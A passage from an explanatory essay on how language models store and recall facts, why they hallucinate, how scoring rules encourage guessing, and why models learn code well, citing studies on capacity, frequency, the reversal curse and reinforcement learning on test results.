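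Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random, plus a workplace determined by the employer. There were 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes log₂(67,200), or 16.0 bits. The other four random details take between 6.6 and 8.2 bits each, for a total of about 47 bits per person, not counting the name. The researchers trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million people and used each model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

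In experiments, language models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter across a wide range of sizes, shapes and data formats. The facts recorded about one person therefore took up about 23 parameters. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Models can also use the stored facts to answer questions, so they retain more than memorised wording.

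Models stored 2 bits per parameter after a thousand exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after a hundred. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored about a twentieth as much from the useful text at a hundred exposures. At a thousand exposures, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Putting a label, such as a website's name, before each useful passage cut the twentyfold loss to twofold, even though nobody specified which labels marked useful text. Filtering a corpus therefore also frees space for facts, especially less common ones.

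Other estimates are of similar size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later figure of 3.6 bits per parameter and uses a range of 2 to 4. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that the number of facts an MLP built in a particular way can store grows almost in proportion to its parameter count W, as W/log W. At 2 bits each, hundreds of billions of parameters would hold the knowledge in Wikipedia many times over. So if a very large model gets an encyclopaedic fact wrong, lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

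### Counting mentions in real corpora

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated how often a fact appears on the web by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that named both Dante and Florence. The method is rough. Of 300 matching documents they read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

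BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data held about ten relevant documents, and over 55% when it held ten thousand. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about obscure subjects, which suggests that those questions aren't harder in themselves.

To test whether having more relevant documents in the training data causes better recall, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they grouped questions by how many relevant documents each had, picked 100 from each group and deleted all the documents relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both did badly on those that had always had few. The second model also trained for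 30% fewer steps, which may explain a little of the decline but is unlikely to explain why it was concentrated in the questions that had lost the most documents.

The researchers extended their trend line and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That forecast is dated, because the largest models at the time had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens and developers now use many trillions.

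Recent work still finds that models recall facts more accurately when those facts appear more often in the training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a model with a fully public corpus, and found that accuracy was more than twice as high for answers with more than 50 supporting documents as for answers with 1–5. There are exceptions for individual facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked learning over stretches of training and found that models forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in a stretch and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

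Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put frequency and model size into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and had an automatic service check the 8,913 that came back. Each reference received a quality score between 0 and 1, the product of a score for authenticity (do the title, authors, year and so on match a real work?) and one for relevance. The formula is

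quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c)

where P is the number of parameters and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, an index of research. The *sigmoid* function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the formula to 16 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token, and obtained a = 1.48, b = 0.46 and c = −5.19, values that make sense with P in billions. The formula then predicts these scores:

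| Parameters | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Model size and the number of works together explain 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and the number of works adds 18%. Much of the remainder probably comes from differences in training, because models of equal size differed by up to 0.23.

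References fit the same pattern. The real works that Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the largest, so the larger model tended to recall less famous works. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years.

However, S is a poor substitute for a count of mentions. Smith and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, and they point out that an additional paper on a topic usually adds new facts instead of repeating old ones. S also affects how hard the question is. A model can draw its ten references on climate change from the best-known of over a million works, but it has to find ten among 32 on rural dropout prevention. The study is also correlational, and its first author co-founded the service that graded the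 references. The other four authors checked that service and found that it never passed a fabricated reference as real.

### Stored facts that a model can't retrieve

A wrong answer may mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare ten questions about each, and collected eight answers per question from 13 models.

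One example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether the model had stored it, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia article up to just before the club's name. In one task the model then had to complete the sentence, and in the other it had to answer a direct question. The fact counted as *encoded* if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were right.

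A fact counted as *known* only if the model passed a stricter test without the article. For example, two differently worded questions asked where Oasis played their first gig, and two asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model had to answer each of the four correctly more than half the time. It took the test both answering immediately and with *thinking*, meaning it could reason in writing first.

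| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known, even with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |

The last three columns cover only encoded facts and add up to the first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them.

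The definitions create part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model reproduces it once, but it doesn't count as known if the model fails one question in four. The test for encoding also gives the model a long passage from the article as a hint. Calderon and colleagues chose this contrast deliberately, because reproducing a fact in any context is evidence that it is stored, whereas someone who knows it can answer however the question is asked. But a model that "cannot recall" a fact by this standard may still answer most questions about it correctly.

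Comparing popular and obscure facts is more informative, because both have to meet the same standard. GPT-5 had encoded 98.4% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 90.7% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 77.8% of the popular ones but only 52.9% of the obscure ones. Kandpal and colleagues had attributed failures on rare facts to weak learning, but in a large recent model, more of these failures seem to come from retrieval.

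Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (2026), a later summary of the research, gives a figure of 5–15% for facts the models had not encoded. Calderon and Yona, who wrote the summary, infer that thinking mostly helps a model reach what it has stored, rather than deduce the answer from other facts. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

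### The reversal curse

The question about the Boardwalk concerns the same fact as the question about Oasis, but in the reverse direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the matching name than a random word.

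Next-token prediction makes this less surprising. A sentence that mentions Oasis before the Boardwalk trains the model to give "Boardwalk" a high probability after "Oasis". It doesn't train the model to predict "Oasis" after "Boardwalk", because the club hasn't appeared yet when the model predicts the band's name. The lookup mechanism in GPT-2 works in the same direction. It retrieves a subject's properties from its name, but won't necessarily retrieve the name from a property.

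*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in a text. On a reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-token prediction but trained on each text both forwards and with its words in reverse order, leaving names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They say that even training on the entire internet would not remove the problem, because a few facts come up constantly and most rarely. An obscure fact may therefore appear in only one order, while a famous one appears somewhere in both.

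In recent models, the effect is much smaller for real facts than for invented celebrities. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 correctly answered 83.0% of direct questions and 74.0% of reversed ones about facts it had encoded, and thinking narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. When the questions were multiple-choice, it did better on the reversed ones, at 90.7% against 86.0% for the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse.

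With "Oasis" among the options, the model may also be starting from the band and retrieving the club, which is the direction it learned. Thinking may work in the same way, if the model writes down likely bands and checks each one. The multiple-choice scores therefore don't show whether the network contains the reverse link, from club to band.

### Whether Wikipedia facts flatter the models

Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to favour it in training, so their test is close to a best case. They kept only facts with a single clear answer that doesn't change over time, and discarded any fact with even one ambiguous question. These criteria suit automatic grading, but they also select facts on which writers are most likely to agree. Even the "obscure" facts, which come from the least-viewed pages in the sample, concern subjects that somebody considered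 notable enough for an encyclopaedia article.

Wikipedia is a tiny part of a corpus like Olmo 3's, but facts that are prominent in Wikipedia are usually prominent elsewhere on the web too. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in Wikipedia and in four other corpora, and the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

Models do worse on knowledge that fewer people write about. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews persistent failures on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent facts. In Smith and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, scored 0.90 for references on climate change and 0.43 for references on school dropout prevention in rural areas. The 95–98% figure therefore applies to stable facts about subjects in an encyclopaedia, and we have little reason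 to expect it to hold for facts such as the opening hours of a village library.

When Kandpal and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia paragraph into the prompt, accuracy was instead highest on the questions with the fewest documents in the corpus, as it had been for people.

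## When predicting text yields false statements

When the prompt doesn't contain the relevant information, a model has only its stored knowledge, and it often answers even when that knowledge is missing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when Kalai was born.

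A plausible false statement like this is a *hallucination*. Predicting text produces falsehoods when a fact is too rare in the corpus to learn, or when an error is so common that the model learns it.

### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model must make a certain number of errors. Their proof compares writing statements with the seemingly easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

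The plausible statements of a given kind divide into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. For one person's birthday, V contains one date and E contains 364. The model's *error rate* is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

Next, set up a classification test. Half of its items come from the corpus, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous statements, and as "invalid" otherwise. The theorem then says

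error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises on both sides of the threshold. An erroneous statement above it has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces it at least twice as often as the test contains it. Suppose that valid statements below the threshold make up 30% of the corpus, and therefore 15% of the test. A model that matches the corpus also puts about 30% of its probability below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that 30%, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must be on errors.

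Those valid statements can take up at most |V|/|E|. This is 1/364, or 0.27%, for a birthday, but 1 for a true-or-false question. The bound is useless in that case, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate one for multiple choice.

The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the corpus those statements make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave these statements too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would lower the loss, so a model at minimum loss has no such imbalance.

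Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. The only date it misclassifies is the true one, which makes up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 100% − 0.27%, or 99.73%, and the actual error rate, 364/365, is the same to two decimals.

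A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, since Kalai and colleagues count that answer as valid. But if the corpus always gives a date, such a model has a δ of 1, and the lower bound on its error rate drops below zero. A model can avoid these errors only by answering differently from the people who wrote its corpus.

### Facts that appear once

The bound is most useful for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

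The share of facts the model has seen only once determines how often it errs. This follows from Alan Turing's estimate of how much a sample has missed. Suppose we shuffle the training data's mentions of birthdays and set the last one aside. It concerns a new person only if no other mention is about the same person. Every mention is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is the share of mentions whose subject appears once. If that share is 20%, about one in five further mentions will concern someone absent from the training data, and the model can only guess the date.

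The exact theorem subtracts three quantities from the once-seen share: 2/364 for birthdays, δ, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It holds with probability at least 99%. With 100 million birthday mentions and a calibrated model, a once-seen share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With only 10,000 mentions, the sampling term is 0.90, so the bound falls below zero and is no longer informative. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the once-seen share, so nobody could prove a much higher lower bound for arbitrary facts.

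Capital cities come up so often in training text that practically none of the facts about them appear only once, and models rarely get them wrong. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that carry over to new sentences. The theorem agrees with the experiments on frequency and explains why a model still makes errors on rare facts even when it has plenty of capacity to store them.

Rarity in the training data doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the work published in *Nature*, point out that authors advertise their publications on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so few references should appear only once. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database. Failure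 to retrieve stored facts, which Calderon and colleagues found to be common, could also contribute.

Some errors are not caused by missing facts. In ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". A model receives this word as a few tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K), which makes its letters hard to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one D.

### Why clean data would not be enough

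These errors arise because a finite corpus has gaps. They aren't copied from the corpus, since the proof assumes it contains no false statements. A model learns that sentences about birthdays end in a date, and it supplies a date even for people it has no information about. A model could avoid such errors by matching the true distribution of text perfectly, which would take an impractical amount of data, or by reprinting random training documents, which would make it useless at predicting new text.

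Adding many "I don't know" replies to the corpus doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem already covers that case and a calibrated model still has to produce dates about as often as the writers do.

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to fitting the distribution of language, so their bound would apply equally to a model that wrote entire paragraphs at once. They reject the common explanation that language models hallucinate because they are "just autocomplete", since human speakers also produce one word at a time. The *Nature* version gives next-word prediction more prominence, but its theorem is just as general.

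### Errors that many people share

The theorem doesn't cover falsehoods already in the corpus. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and found that larger models repeated more of them. This makes sense for models that had mostly learned to predict text, because a larger model can more closely match how often writers make each claim, including the mistaken ones.

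The trend of 2021 was not a permanent feature of large models. Kalai and colleagues cite research from 2022 to 2024 as evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. One of the studies they cite, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, found that conversations with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, which would be surprising if the model had endorsed them. This evidence is too old to give an error rate for the models of 2026.

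Misconceptions are probably easier to correct than errors about obscure people's birthdays. A well-known misconception usually has well-known rebuttals, so the corpus contains the truth as well as the error, and post-training only has to make the model more likely to state the truth. People who compare answers can also recognise a famous myth, whereas they can't tell that an obscure person's birthday is wrong, and the model may never have learned the right date.

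Misconceptions that many people share are harder to detect from a model's answers than made-up details. Someone who asks three times for a birthday the model hasn't learned may get three different dates, a sign that the answers are unreliable. But a model that has learned a misconception can give the same wrong answer every time.

### How grading rewards a guess

When a model lacks a fact, post-training can at least teach it to say so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might earn a point and can't lose one, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance.

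Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" still scores zero. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score p − (1 − p)L by giving it. The expected scores are these:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
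| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Answering raises the expected score if the probability of being right, p, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds the qualification that guessing on an open question beats abstaining only if the model has some information about the answer, because a random string will practically never be right. On a multiple-choice test, even a blind guess has a positive expected score.

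The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on how wrong answers are scored. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues gave both models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −56.2 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

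When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of its additional answers were right, so it had mostly been right to decline those questions.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which that answer may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by these scores, so the researchers expect the benchmarks to favour models that guess.

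They propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. To test this, they used a simple method for reducing hallucinations in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They ran four models at default settings in February 2026. The table gives the results without a stated penalty, as percentages of questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

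| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude. It also lowered accuracy in all four, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the rules, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model used it to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

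These results don't show that leaderboards caused the models to guess. Stating the rules didn't eliminate the overconfidence. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Changing the reward during training is a more direct test. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and gave models credit for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that rewards influence guessing, but doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from the tests their makers use.

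### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. They number all possible models and questions, then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which means every model gets at least one question wrong.

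They also claim that every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. As written, the proof doesn't establish this, because it assigns question k to model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model gets only one question. Repeating every model infinitely often in the list would fix the proof.

The more serious difficulty is applying the theorem to actual questions. It shows that every model would make mistakes on some set of right answers, but the proof constructs those answers to ensure this, and birthdays and capital cities aren't like that. It also counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, even declining to answer. Mohsin and colleagues give a stronger example, the *halting problem* of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Even here, they acknowledge that a model could refuse to answer, though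 it would then be incomplete.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. For example, a program that answered questions from a stored list, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use.

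How often a model should decline to answer is a harder question. The *Nature* version acknowledges that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so a test that specifies this differs from ordinary use. The test's three categories (right, wrong and no answer) also ignore how harmful an error is and leave out hedged replies such as "I would guess".

### Error rates in 2026 and the effect of search

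*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. A language model wrote the 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, according to Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers.

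In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, at 57%, but it was far from the most cautious model. The blog Live in the Future gives its hallucination rate as 86%. If that second-hand figure is right, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (86% of the remaining 43%) and gave no answer to only about 6%. The lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20, which means that model answered at most 17% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy.

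Both benchmarks consist of difficult questions, so their error rates don't apply to everyday use. They do show that a model can learn to answer many more factual questions correctly without learning to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

With a search tool, a model can find and read a fact instead of recalling it. This should help most with rare facts, as it did when Kandpal and colleagues put the relevant paragraph into the prompt. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools also helped on a newer test from Google. How much search helps depends on whether it finds the right page. Mohsin and colleagues warn that a model can take in only a limited amount of retrieved text and that the ranking of results is noisy. When a misconception is popular, the top results may repeat it.

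*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, even with search, because some questions have no available answer. If someone's birthday isn't published anywhere, a search won't find it, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" will still reward the model for guessing a date.

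## Why code is learned well

One possible reason language models do well at code is that a faulty program often fails as soon as someone runs it, whereas a made-up birthday looks just like a real one. Another possible reason is premise 2 of the common argument, that working code is frequent and consistent in the corpus. This premise combines two claims, that code is predictable and that published code is mostly correct. They need separate tests because a common mistake is as easy to predict as a common right answer.

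### How predictable code is

Ten years before ChatGPT, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, asked whether programs are as repetitive as ordinary prose. They used an *n-gram model*, which predicts each token by counting what followed the same few tokens elsewhere. A 4-gram model looks back three tokens:

P(a₄ | a₁a₂a₃) = (times a₁a₂a₃a₄ occurs) / (times a₁a₂a₃ occurs)

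If the tokens `i < 10` occur 200 times in a project and a semicolon follows them 190 times, the model gives the semicolon a probability of 95%. A sequence that never occurred in training would get a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal, so the researchers applied *smoothing*, which reserves a little probability for unseen sequences.

"On the Naturalness of Software" compared two standard collections of English text with ten open-source Java projects of 62,000 to 1.5 million lines, with the comments removed. For the English text and for each project, the researchers trained a model on 90% of the lines, measured its cross-entropy on the other 10%, and averaged the results over ten random splits. For English, cross-entropy was about 10 bits per token when the model used only the frequencies of single tokens, and slightly under 8 bits when it used longer contexts. For Java, it fell to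 under 2 bits in some cases. A cross-entropy of 8 bits corresponds to a choice among 256 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits to a choice among four.

Some of Java's regularity must come from each project's own names and habits rather than the language's strict syntax. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project and tested it on nine others. Although the projects share a syntax, the model always predicted the other projects worse than held-out lines from its own. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) accounts for grammar in several ways and still finds Java more repetitive than English, which suggests that programmers choose to repeat themselves. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) puts the gap at 3 to 4 bits per token, which makes code 8 to 16 times as predictable (2³ to 2⁴), even though programmers constantly invent new names.

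A language model can predict most of a program's tokens correctly and still write a program that fails. After `for (i = 0; i`, a programmer might write `<` or `<=`, and local patterns don't determine which is correct. The wrong choice makes the loop run one time too many or too few. The brackets and semicolons nearby are almost certain, so they lower the model's average loss without making this choice easier.

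*CodeBERT-nt* (2022) cites evidence that lines with bugs are, on average, less predictable than lines without them. A model trained to predict code is therefore less likely to reproduce one programmer's slip than a mistake that many programmers share.

Models don't simply write the most conventional code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) applied the n-gram measure to code by people and by language models and found that the models' code was not consistently more predictable. Whose code was more predictable depended largely on the programming language.

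### Whether published code is correct

"Correct" code can mean code that compiles (can be translated into machine instructions), passes its tests, is secure against hostile input, or does what people wanted. Most published code probably compiles, because programmers seldom release software they can't run, but the other standards are harder to meet.

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding ability, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a GitHub issue with the change that resolved it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of the tests for each problem pass both before and after the change. The published code could therefore pass those tests while still containing a bug or lacking a feature.

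One of the problems comes from Django, a framework for building websites. It checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, in which the dollar sign was meant to mark the end of the name. In Python, the dollar sign also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended with one. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. The old pattern ran without errors and worked on ordinary names. Programmers usually end such patterns with a dollar sign, so a model that learns what they usually write will tend to learn the mistake.

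Heavily tested software has similar problems. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers ran a memory checker on every change and tested the program with generated inputs around the clock. Even so, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists 13 bugs that the team fixed in a single release. In several of them, Bun used memory that it had already freed, an error that attackers can often exploit.

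Models can reproduce published code in great detail. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench problems. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for a Django login function from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the astronomy package Astropy word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave a username fix, with line numbers, from the problem's ID alone. A model that has memorised a fix may well have memorised the faulty version too, since earlier releases contain it.

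When Sumner had Claude translate Bun from one language into another, Claude carried over an off-by-one error from the original. The error was in the code Claude was translating and may not have been in its training corpus. These cases undermine the premise that frequent code is correct code, though they don't establish how often models write insecure code from scratch.

### A test with rare programming languages

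If models are good at code because the corpus contains so much of it, they should do much worse in languages that hardly anyone uses. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted them in Python, JavaScript and five *esoteric* languages, which were designed to be strange. All seven languages can express the same algorithms. For the esoteric ones, the prompt included the language's documentation. A solution counted only if it gave exactly the right output on all six test inputs.

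| Language | What a program consists of | GitHub repositories with the language's tag | Best score of any model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | ordinary code | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | eight commands that act on a tape of memory | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | commands on a two-dimensional grid | 86 | 11.2% |
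| Unlambda | combinations of a few basic functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | dialogue in the form of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

No model solved any problem in the esoteric languages beyond the easiest quarter when given the documentation, either alone or with three worked examples. The best models could write the algorithms in Python, so unfamiliarity with the algorithms was evidently not the cause.

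Sharma and Chopra attribute this to leaving the training distribution, but their figures only partly fit that explanation. The models did best on Befunge-98, which has fewer repositories than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck. They solved two problems in Shakespeare, the rarest language, and none in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are also hard by design. Even with a manual, a Python programmer who knows how to sort a list would struggle to do it in Brainfuck, which has only eight commands.

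A cleaner comparison would use a rare but easy language, just as a shift cipher of 12 is rarer than one of 13 but no harder. An earlier experiment that Sharma and Chopra describe comes closer, because it used little-known languages derived from Python. Examples in the prompt raised accuracy in one of these, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%, but raised it by only 0.8 percentage points on average in the esoteric languages. Models can apparently transfer some of their skill to a new notation if it resembles one they know.

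### Repeated attempts and pass-at-k

Because a computer can test a program automatically, a model can be useful even if most of its attempts fail. Researchers measure this with *pass-at-k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, they sample n attempts, count the number c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. Suppose that 2 of 10 attempts pass. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these contain only failures, so pass-at-5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A simpler estimate would treat 20% as the exact success rate and give 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, but this method gives results that are too low on average.

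If a model has a 20% chance of writing a correct program, five independent attempts give it a 67% chance of producing at least one, which a reliable set of tests can identify. If the chance is 10%, 22 attempts raise it to 90%. Extra attempts are much less useful for a question such as the capital of Australia if nobody can check the answer. A majority vote would only pick the model's most common answer, whereas a checker can pick out a right answer that the model rarely gives.

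### Reinforcement learning on test results

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same check during training. For code, a typical version works as follows:

1. The model receives a problem that comes with unit tests.
2. It writes several solutions, for example eight.
3. A separate program runs the tests. A solution that passes them all earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0.
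4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem. If two of the eight solutions pass, the average is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below.
5. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the successful solutions and lowers it for those in the failures, in proportion to these differences. A limit on the size of each update keeps the training stable.
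6. The updated model writes solutions to further problems, and the cycle repeats.

The model learns from its own attempts, without a human solution to copy, but it needs at least one success. If it makes eight attempts at a problem and they all fail, their rewards are equal and it learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, all eight fail more than 99% of the time.

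### Whether the training adds ability

Training that can only reinforce a model's own successes may not teach it to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after such training. They reasoned that if training extends a model's abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem.

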